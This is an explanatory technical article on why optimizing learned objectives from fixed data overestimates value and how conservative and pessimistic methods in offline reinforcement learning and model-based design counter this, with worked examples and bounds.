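# Conservatism in Offline Reinforcement Learning and in Optimization Against Learned Objectives

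## Optimizing a learned objective from fixed data

Offline optimization is the task of choosing an action, strategy or design using a fixed set of past records, with no chance to test the choice first. The records rarely contain the best possible choice, so the usual method is to fit a model that predicts how good any choice would be, then search for the choice with the highest predicted value. The fitted model is called a *learned objective* because the search maximizes it in place of the true objective, which is unavailable. This method can produce a treatment rule from hospital records or a protein design from past laboratory measurements. A *reward model*, fitted to human judgments of a language model's answers, is also a learned objective.

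A search for high predicted scores tends to leave the region that the data cover. Inputs outside that region are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data used to fit the model, and the model's predictions for them are untested. Because the search favors high predictions, it also favors inputs whose scores the model predicts too high (*overestimation*). *Conservatism* refers to methods that make an optimizer avoid or discount inputs that the data do not support. *Pessimism* is the form of conservatism that optimizes a deliberately low estimate of value, such as the bottom of a confidence interval, instead of the best guess.

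Two research fields study the problem. Offline reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, and offline model-based optimization deals with single designs.

### Sequences of decisions

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, start from the standard formalism. At each step a decision-maker finds itself in a *state* $s$ (a patient's condition, a robot's camera image), takes an *action* $a$, receives a numerical *reward* $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

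$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

In the offline version, the learner never acts. It has a fixed list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ that some *behaviour policy* produced. The learner may not know what that policy was. The data could have come from sources such as doctors, a mixture of older robot controllers, or a website's previous software.

Take an invented clinic with two patient states and two treatments, and a discount factor of 0.9. Its files contain these transitions:

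| State | Treatment | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Tablets | 0 | Improving |
| Ill | Surgery | 0.6 | Discharge |
| Improving | Tablets | 1 | Discharge |
| Improving | Surgery | no record | no record |

Surgery gives its reward immediately, while tablets give theirs a step later. To compare the two, the learner needs a *Q-function*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For an ill patient, surgery has a value of 0.6, and tablets followed by tablets have a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the clinic's doctors chose evenly between the two for ill patients, their behaviour policy earned 0.75 on average. Always giving tablets is better, and the learner can find this policy without treating any new patients.

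The calculation used a general identity, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right], \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The value $Q$ of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. A *Bellman update* computes this sum using the current guess at $Q$ and adopts the result as the new guess. Each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$ (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). With $\gamma = 0.9$, fifty updates reduce that error to at most about half a percent of its initial size.

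To find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one, the learner replaces the average over $a'$ with a maximum. *Fitted Q-iteration*, which Ernst and colleagues published in 2005, does this through a series of ordinary regressions. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts with $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere. In each iteration, it computes a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s', a')$ for every recorded transition, then fits $Q_{k+1}$ to these targets by least squares. The final policy takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state.

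On the clinic's files, round one reproduces the immediate rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. Round two raises the value of tablets for an ill patient to 0.9, which is now higher than the value of surgery. But round two also takes a maximum over both treatments for an improving patient, and no doctor ever operated on one. A table leaves the value of that surgery at zero, while a neural network outputs some number for it. If that number is larger than 1, it enters the target, and the files contain no data to correct it.

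Learning from single transitions has an advantage over copying whole case histories. Levine and colleagues point out that if one record shows a way from state 1 to state 2, and an unrelated record shows a way from 2 to 3, a good method should learn to get from 1 to 3, even though no record shows the whole trip. But no method can find rewards that the data give no hint of. Levine and colleagues treat this limit as unfixable and assume from there on that the records include high-reward behaviour. This property is called *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset contains the states and actions that a given policy would visit.

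### Single designs

The design problem drops the sequence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, define it by a dataset of $N$ designs with measured scores, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, and an unknown function $f$ that produced the scores. The task is to output the design $x$ with the highest $f(x)$. The common recipe first trains a neural network $f_\phi$ to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the recorded scores. It then improves a design by gradient ascent, changing $x$ a little at a time in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

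$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x f_\phi(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the design after the last step is the output. There are no further states and no Bellman update, so errors cannot compound across iterations as they can in fitted Q-iteration. The search can still reach designs far from the data.

Other methods skip the explicit search. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), they train a generative model on the designs themselves, for instance one that maps a desired score back to a design. These methods also have few high-scoring examples to learn from, and a model asked for a design that scores higher than any in the data must extrapolate.

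Kim and colleagues describe the offline setting as a "zero-round" version of active learning, the practice of choosing which experiments to run next. A laboratory with experiments left to run should seek out designs that the model is unsure of, since unexpected results can guide later experiments. When no experiments are left, it should avoid such designs, because it can't use what it learns from a bad result.

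### Why people accept the restriction

Reinforcement learning ordinarily improves by trial and error, which is often unacceptable in medicine because early policies perform badly. Levine and colleagues judge that deploying a partially trained policy on patients would be "out of the question". Simulation is little help because, as Jiang and Xie note, patients are part of the environment and nobody has accurate simulators of their biology and psychology. Normal care does, however, produce many records. The MIMIC-III dataset holds about 60,000 records from intensive care units, and researchers have applied Q-learning to it to propose treatments for sepsis and settings for ventilators. Mild cases rarely receive treatment, so the treated patients in such records tend to be sicker, and a naive learner may conclude that drugs cause death.

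In protein engineering, the obstacle is the cost of testing. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has a set of protein sequences with a measured property of each, such as fluorescence, and wants a new sequence that scores higher than all of them. Each test takes laboratory work, so she can run only a few. She can't rely on theory instead. Kim and colleagues observe that changing a single amino acid in a protein's chain can shift its properties abruptly, and that across the field's benchmark problems, mechanisms tend to be least understood where evaluation is most expensive. The engineer therefore has to decide whether to trust her model's predictions about the sequences that look promising.

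### Why a good held-out score proves little

In ordinary supervised learning she would have a standard way to answer it. She would hold back part of the data, measure the model's error there, and expect about the same error in use. Jiang and Xie call this fact under-appreciated and give the inequality behind it. For a fixed classifier tested on $n$ independent examples, the measured error rate lies within

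$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 held-back examples and 95% confidence, that is a margin of 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the classifier. The guarantee concerns inputs from the same distribution as the held-back ones, and it supposes that the world goes on supplying them.

In offline optimization, the optimizer chooses the inputs on which the model must be accurate. The training data determine the fitted model, and the model guides the search, so the new inputs follow a different distribution that depends on the data that trained the model. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift*. The relationship between input and outcome stays the same, so a given protein glows as brightly as before. But the model now has to predict well for the sequences it rates as exceptional, rather than for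 typical ones. Its error on designed sequences therefore has "an unknown and possibly complex relationship" to its error on the training data.

They also offer a partial repair, which builds a range of plausible scores for a designed protein. It weights each data point by the ratio of the probability that the search proposes it to the probability that the original sampling would have produced it. The ranges come with a guarantee for any prediction model, but the ratios are of no use for proteins the original sampling had no chance of producing.

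Low prediction error may not be the right goal. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) argues that a model which orders candidates correctly will find the best one even if all its predicted scores are wrong, and reports better results from ranking models than from twenty existing methods. A theoretical paper, *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), proves tighter guarantees for ranking than for regression, but identifies the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error. This second result seems more important, because a ranking model also has to extend an order learned from old designs to new ones.

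*Importance sampling* is the counterpart of a held-out test for sequences of decisions. It weights each recorded history by how much likelier the new policy is to produce it than the behaviour policy was. Jiang and Xie illustrate how much data this can require with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy tossed a coin at every step. If the new policy always takes the first action, only about one recorded history in a million agrees with it for 20 steps, and the rest get a weight of zero. Companies use the method in one-step problems, such as choosing which article to show a reader, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the horizon unless the new policy stays very close to the old one. Estimates that use a Q-function can avoid this exponential growth, but they rely on assumptions about the model that the data may not be able to confirm.

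Errors can also build up after deployment. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result of Ross and colleagues (2011) on an easier problem, in which the learner imitates the correct action recorded in every state. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can take it to a state unlike its training data, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies and more mistakes can follow. If it can collect correct answers in the states it actually reaches, the bound grows as $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing, and the second is one.

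### From batch to offline

For most of its history, the field was called *batch reinforcement learning*. Its two classic algorithms were fitted Q-iteration and least-squares policy iteration. The second, which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in 2003, evaluates the current policy with a linear formula fitted to the batch, switches to the actions with the highest estimated values, and repeats. Researchers knew early that this kind of learning could be unstable even on good data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites 1995 work by Gordon for the fact that fitted Q-iteration may oscillate and never settle. Still, the models and problems were small. One application that Levine and colleagues list, a 2008 project, used recordings of seizures in mouse brains to learn how often to stimulate the brain to prevent them.

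Deep neural networks allowed Q-learning to be applied to much larger datasets. In 2018 Kalashnikov and colleagues described QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 logged attempts by robots. It worked when trained on the logs alone, but further practice on real robots improved it considerably. By then other groups were finding that standard algorithms could fail badly when they could not collect new data, and they traced the failures to actions absent from the existing data.

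The 2020 tutorial reviewed this work and argued for the term "offline" because "batch" also described algorithms that collect a batch of data, update on it, and then collect another. Its central claim was that learning from fixed data requires answering "what if" questions, because a policy can only improve on the behavior in the data by acting differently, and the guarantees of standard machine learning don't extend to those actions.

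Later remedies fall into three families. Some methods train the learned objective to give low scores to inputs without support in the data, as conservative Q-learning does for actions and conservative objective models do for designs. Others keep the optimizer near the data by limiting how far the new policy can move from the behaviour policy or another trusted *reference policy*, often using *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The rest estimate the model's uncertainty, commonly from the disagreement within an *ensemble* of separately trained models, and reject or lower the scores of inputs where the uncertainty is high.

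## How the optimizer finds the model's errors

Even when a model's errors average to zero, they can mislead an optimizer, because a search for the highest prediction selects candidates whose values the model overestimates along with good ones.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the worth of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest illustration, three options are each truly worth zero, and the analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option and trusts its estimate will get 0.85 less than expected, on average.

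The overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates, all truly worth 0 | Average estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

This growth is slow. With $n$ candidates and normal errors, the average overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, which is about 5.3 for a million candidates.

Picking the wrong option does no harm when all options have the same true value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) considers three options whose true values are evenly spaced, and fixes a simulation error that made the curse fade too quickly as the spacing grew. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the corrected overestimate is 0.54, where the 2006 paper had 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, the overestimate is 0.21 and the analyst picks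 the best option 92% of the time.

Correlated errors weaken the curse. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the winner's overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The part of the error that all candidates share makes the forecast wrong but cannot affect which candidate wins. In a fitted model, similar designs tend to share errors because their predictions rely on the same records, so a thousand slight variants of one protein may act like only a few independent candidates. More measurements also help. Averaging four times as many independent measurements for each estimate halves the error and therefore the overestimate.

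Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment. Suppose the candidates' true values vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $v_i$ has error variance $\sigma_i^2$. With normal distributions, the expected true value of candidate $i$, given its estimate, is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(v_i-\mu)$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate toward the mean, with noisier estimates pulled further. Suppose there are 100 candidates, with $\mu = 0$ and both variances equal to 1. The highest raw estimate averages 3.55. Shrinkage halves it to 1.77, which is the winner's average true value. The adjustment removes the disappointment only if the assumed mean and variances are right. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, notes that he and his co-authors published a similar analysis a year after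 Smith and Winkler. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian models, which can estimate the mean and spread from the whole set of candidates.

When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so the analyst picks the same option but expects less of it. Unequal noise can change the choice. With $\mu=0$ and $\tau=1$, an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2 and becomes the better option. A model fitted to a fixed dataset has unequal noise, since its predictions are usually better near the data than far away. The Bayesian correction therefore favors candidates close to the data, but it needs an estimate of the model's error where there are no measurements.

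Other corrections have a similar difficulty. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, compares ways to estimate the value of the best of several treatments. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner using one part of the data and estimates its value using another, performs best when the treatments are similar. Resampling methods often have low error when the differences are moderate. Cross-fitting needs data on the winner, which an offline optimizer often lacks.

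### What sequential decisions add

A search for one design selects the highest estimate once, whereas fitted Q-iteration does so every time it computes a target, because each target contains a maximum over estimated values. Suppose ten actions are equally good in the next state and the Q-function's estimates of their values have independent errors with standard deviation 0.065. The maximum then overestimates that state's value by about 0.1 on average.

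The overestimate then passes into the estimate for the preceding state, which supplies the target for the state before that. Learning one estimate from another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. If every update adds 0.1, then after $k$ updates the total overestimate is

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the overestimate approaches a limit of 10. It is about 1 after ten updates and about 6.3 after a hundred. At the limit, every estimate equals its own target, so the training loss can be zero while every value is 10 too high.

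The error can also grow without limit. Training a neural network to give a higher value to a recorded action may raise its output for similar, unrecorded actions, which then raises the next target. For example, suppose a single weight $w$ determines both predictions, so that the network predicts $w$ for a recorded action and $2w$ for an unrecorded action in the state that follows. If the reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.99, each update replaces $w$ with $0.99 \times 2w$. After ten updates, $w$ is more than 900 times its starting value, although the true value of both actions is zero. Exact Bellman updates would shrink the error each time, but here fitting the value of the recorded action also changes the prediction for the unrecorded one, which no data constrains.

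Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the accumulation as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k$ be the distance between the learned Q-function and the best achievable one after round $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the learned Q-function and the exact Bellman target for that round. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

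Training reduces $\delta_k$ directly only for recorded states and actions. The maximum in the last term covers all actions, including unrecorded ones, so errors for unrecorded actions carry over into the values of recorded actions.

### Experiments on fixed data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values given to unfamiliar actions, and listed three causes. First, the data may contain nothing close to the action. Second, when outcomes are random, the few recorded outcomes may misrepresent the true odds, as when a rare treatment happened to work both times a doctor tried it. Third, training weights each action by how often it appears, so a network may fit the common actions well but poorly fit the ones the new policy prefers.

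To see how much this matters, they trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. DDPG trains a *critic* network to estimate the Q-function and an *actor* network to choose the actions that the critic rates highest. Each offline agent learned from one of three datasets:

- **Final buffer:** everything a DDPG agent experienced during a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to produce varied data.
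- **Concurrent:** the experience of a second DDPG agent that was learning by acting at the same time. Both agents trained on exactly the same records.
- **Imitation:** a million transitions from an expert, namely a DDPG agent that had finished training.

In all three cases, the offline agents performed much worse than the agents that produced the data, and their value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates rose rapidly, and it failed to learn.

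The concurrent experiment seems the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and data and the gap still appeared in every trial. The agents differed in that one of them chose the actions recorded in the dataset. When that agent overrated an action, it tried the action, recorded the poor result and corrected its estimate. The offline agent could overrate an action that the other agent never took, and no later data would correct the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation need not make value estimates too high on average, but choosing the action with the highest estimate turns the errors into persistent overestimation.

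They also proved that, in a deterministic environment, a dataset can be used to evaluate a policy exactly for every reward function only if the policy never leaves the recorded transitions. Their algorithm, which keeps actions close to the recorded ones, produced stable value estimates on the same Hopper tasks. This fits their diagnosis, though the algorithm also computed targets differently, giving more weight to the lower of two value estimates.

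Kumar and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem. They trained soft actor-critic on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's true returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and adding training samples did not close the gap. Returns improved early in training and then fell sharply, which resembles overfitting, except that more data normally reduces overfitting.

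A comparison between datasets suggests that unrecorded actions are the cause. Ordinary actor-critic learning often did well on a million transitions from a random policy but broke down on data from a near-optimal policy. A random policy tries every kind of action, which gives the critic some evidence about each, while a near-optimal policy takes few bad actions, so the critic has little evidence about them. The two policies also visit different states, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of actions.

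Kumar and colleagues observed errors spreading in a small grid world where the task was to walk from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy mostly walked to the bottom-right. Standard updates carried large errors from rarely visited squares into squares that the data covered well. Evaluating only the behaviour policy reduced the spread but gave a poor solution, because that policy mostly headed for the wrong corner. Allowing any action with reasonable support in the data kept the errors contained and gave a solution closer to the best route.

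Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard deep Q-learning can work reasonably well on some fixed datasets. A diverse dataset leaves fewer actions without data.

### Why lower average error need not help

An optimizer's result depends on the worst errors it can reach. Suppose two models predict the quality of the same thousand designs. The first is wrong by 0.1 on every design, in either direction. The second is exactly right on 999 designs but overrates a worthless one by 5, enough to make it look like the best. The second model's average error is only 0.005, but optimizing against it selects the worthless design, while optimizing against the first selects a design within 0.2 of the best.

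Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for Q-learning with a similar structure. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies from which the learner may choose, $V^{\pi_k}$ the true value of the policy it has after round $k$, and $V^*$ the value of the best policy:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[|V^{\pi_k}-V^*|\right] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

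Here $\delta$ bounds the error in any one update, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. In each state, the bound uses the largest error of any allowed policy. The factor $C(\Pi)$ grows when allowed policies visit states that are rare in the data, and may be infinite if they visit states absent from the data. The term $\alpha(\Pi)$ accounts for the loss from leaving the best policy out of the set. A smaller set lowers the error terms and raises $\alpha(\Pi)$. At a discount factor of 0.99 the multiplier in front is 9,900, so the inequality is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

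A stronger search can therefore make things worse, as Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed on simulated robot tasks in *Policy Agnostic RL*. Their method draws 32 actions from a policy already trained on the data, keeps the ten that the critic rates highest, and improves each with ten small gradient steps. For comparison, they replaced this with the *cross-entropy method*, which starts from random actions, keeps the few with the highest predicted values, samples new actions around them, and repeats. The critic was trained with a conservative algorithm, so it already had some protection against overrating actions.

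After offline training, the cross-entropy search scored at or near zero on every task tested, including maze navigation and kitchen manipulation. The paper's own method scored between 59 and 88 on a 100-point scale on those two families of tasks. The search found actions whose predicted values far exceeded the returns they earned, even on a kitchen task whose dataset contained optimal actions. The training algorithm also used the search to choose every action, so overrated actions could enter the training targets too.

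More searching sometimes helped. On a tabletop task with a robot arm, drawing 32 actions from the trained policy instead of one raised the score by 33% after further practice. The cross-entropy method also did better when it started from a trained policy. Before further practice, Mark and colleagues' method was still 42% better across the tasks tested, but the cross-entropy method caught up on several of them during that practice. They suspect that the cross-entropy method averages different behaviors. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, an average of the two runs into it.

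These results correspond to two forms of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. In the regressional form, choosing the highest score also selects for noise, which is the optimizer's curse. In the extremal form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values, as when a critic rates actions unlike any in its data. More measurements of the same kind reduce the noise but do little about the extremal form unless they cover the region where the search ends up. This may be why extra expert data did not help on HalfCheetah.

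### Recognizing the failure

Some signs of the failure are visible in the model and the dataset, but others appear only after someone runs the chosen policy or builds the chosen design.

| Sign | How to check | New trials needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value well above realized value | Run the policy or test the design, then compare | Yes |
| True score falling while the predicted score rises | Test versions saved at several points in the search | Yes |
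| Values above the possible maximum | Compute the limit from the rewards and discount factor | No |
| Values that keep climbing or swing widely | Plot the average prediction during training | No |
| Chosen inputs far from the data | Measure the distance to the nearest records, or the input's probability under a model of the behaviour policy | No |

The most direct evidence that the optimizer has found the model's errors is the gap between predicted and realized value. Kumar and colleagues measure this gap by running the policy and subtracting the returns it earns from the values its Q-function predicted. A large positive gap means the Q-function overestimated. The test needs only the final policy, but it requires running that policy, so in medicine it could reveal a bad treatment rule only after patients had received the treatment.

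Testing saved versions shows when the true score began to fall. The predicted score usually keeps rising after that point, so it can't be used alone to decide when to stop. The same can happen with plain gradient ascent on a learned design score. Kumar and colleagues found that performance sometimes declined in long training runs even with their own remedy, and they called for a stopping rule similar to the use of validation error in supervised learning.

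If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so any higher prediction must be wrong. In the kitchen tasks of Mark and colleagues, rewards were never positive, so no true value could be either. When they trained a critic by ordinary regression on one of these tasks, the cross-entropy search found actions with large positive predicted values. A critic restricted to a fixed range of values overestimated less, but comparing its predictions with the maximum possible value can miss its errors, because a wrong value within the range still looks possible.

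Unstable value estimates are another warning sign. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy for each game, and the best-performing algorithms also had stable value estimates. Stable estimates can still be wrong. For example, the constant overestimate in the earlier calculation settles at a value 10 too high. Unstable estimates can also be too low, as when Kumar and colleagues saw those of Fujimoto's algorithm diverge downward on one walking task.

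Distance from the data shows where a prediction lacks support, but not how large the error is. A better policy may differ from the behaviour policy in some ways that the data support well. Kumar and colleagues argue that a flexible network's error depends more on whether the data contain an action at all than on how common it is. In a dataset of a million transitions, an action that the behaviour policy chose 2% of the time has about 20,000 records. A distance measure based on how typical an action is would still flag it.

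## What pessimism guarantees and what data it needs

Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from each estimate to get a *lower confidence bound*, then choose the option with the highest bound. The penalty shrinks as the number of records behind the estimate grows. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimate's error, the true value is no lower than the bound.

Suppose a dataset contains trials of two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and each action's penalty is 1 divided by the square root of its number of trials.

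| Action | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 (the maximum) |

Pessimism picks A. A greedy rule picks B for its higher average, and an optimistic rule picks B for its higher upper bound. Optimism is suitable when you can still run experiments.

The constant 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, derive the penalty from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded results is likely to be from its true mean:

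$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of trials of action $a$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that at least one interval misses its true value. For two actions and 95% confidence, the constant is 1.48 instead of 1. The lower bounds fall to 0.45 and 0.06, so the pessimistic choice is still A.

After only four trials, B may still be better than A, in which case picking A is a mistake. How likely this is depends on how good such actions usually are. Suppose single trials vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true values of actions vary around some mean with a standard deviation of 0.2. If that mean is 0.5, Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula gives B an expected value of 0.62 and A 0.59, so pessimism picks the action with the lower expected value. If the mean is 0.3, B's expected value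 is 0.50 and A's is 0.58, so pessimism picks the action with the higher one.

The choice also depends on whether the decision-maker wants the highest guaranteed value or the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the best action's true value minus the chosen action's. If both intervals contain the true values, A is worth at least 0.5 and B at least 0.3, so A has the higher guaranteed value. But B has the smaller worst-case regret. The regret from choosing A could be as high as 0.5, if A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1. The regret from choosing B is at most 0.4, if A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.3.

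Pessimism limits regret to an amount that depends on how well the data cover the best action. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one that pessimism chooses, and suppose every action's interval contains its true value. The true value of $\hat a$ is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of $a^*$ because pessimism chooses the action with the highest lower bound. The lower bound of $a^*$ is at most $2b(a^*)$ below its true value, so the regret is at most $2b(a^*)$. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe this inequality as folklore. It does not include the penalties of the other actions, so the dataset can contain many poorly tested bad actions without weakening the guarantee.

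A greedy rule has no such protection. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 910 trials of the best action and one trial of each of 90 others. At least one of those 90 almost certainly gave 1, so the greedy rule picks a bad action and gets 0.25 less reward on average than the best action would give. Under the penalty formula with $\delta = 0.001$, an action that gave 1 in its only trial has a lower bound of −1.46, compared with 0.42 for the best action. More data need not help the greedy rule, because Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500, there is a problem in which about 91% of the records are expected to come from the best action and the greedy rule still gets almost 0.3 less reward on average.

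### Pessimism over a sequence of decisions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this kind of guarantee to sequences with an algorithm called *pessimistic value iteration*. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$ and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, without discounting. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. At each step $h$, it estimates the Bellman target for every state and action, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$, and takes the best action in each state:

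$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right] - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

Hats mark estimates from the data, and $\hat V_{H+1}$ is zero because no reward follows the last step. The algorithm also clips each $\hat Q_h$ to between 0 and the most reward the remaining steps could give. When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the penalty can again be inversely proportional to the square root of a count. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives it as $CH\ln(HSA/\delta)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records of that state and action at that step, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $C$ is a constant.

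If the invented clinic's files contain 100 records of each of the three treatments that doctors tried, the simple penalty is 0.1 for each. For an improving patient, tablets have a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Surgery for an improving patient has no records, so its penalty is large enough to reduce its value to zero, whatever a network predicts. For an ill patient, tablets then have a value of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71 and surgery 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the algorithm correctly chooses tablets. If only four ill patients had received tablets, the penalty for that treatment would be 0.5 and its value 0.31, so the algorithm would choose surgery and lose 0.3 per patient.

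Jin and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is valid, the learned policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. In the clinic, the sum includes the penalties for giving tablets to ill patients and then to improving ones, but not the penalty for surgery. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the files contain ten operations or ten thousand.

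The proof starts from the difference between the exact Bellman target and the penalized estimate, which Jin and colleagues write as $\iota_h(s,a)$. They show that the shortfall is the sum of three terms:

- **Along the best policy's path:** the expected total of $\iota_h$.
- **Along the learned policy's path:** minus the expected total of $\iota_h$.
- **From imperfect maximization:** the loss if the learned policy fails to pick the highest estimates. This is never positive here, because the algorithm always picks them.

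If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, the penalized estimate never exceeds the exact target. Then $\iota_h$ is never negative, so the term for the learned policy's path can only reduce the shortfall. The penalized estimate is also at most $2\Gamma_h$ below the target, because the estimate may already be too low by up to $\Gamma_h$ before the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma_h$. The shortfall is therefore at most $2\Gamma_h$ per step along the best policy's path.

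Without the penalty, the term for the learned policy's own path can be large. Jin and colleagues attribute this to *spurious correlation*, which is the optimizer's curse over many steps. The best policy's path does not depend on the data, so the errors along it are not selected to be favorable.

Counting records is impossible when there are too many states to list. For such problems, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$. The penalty becomes

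$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\Lambda_h$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the recorded state-action pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The penalty is small wherever the data contain many records with similar features, even if no record has exactly that state and action. If the data cover the best policy's path well, four times as many trajectories halve the bound on the shortfall. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm faces some linear problem and dataset in which its expected shortfall is at least a constant fraction of the same uncertainty sum. Their upper and lower bounds differ by the factor $\beta$, which grows with $d$ and $H$.

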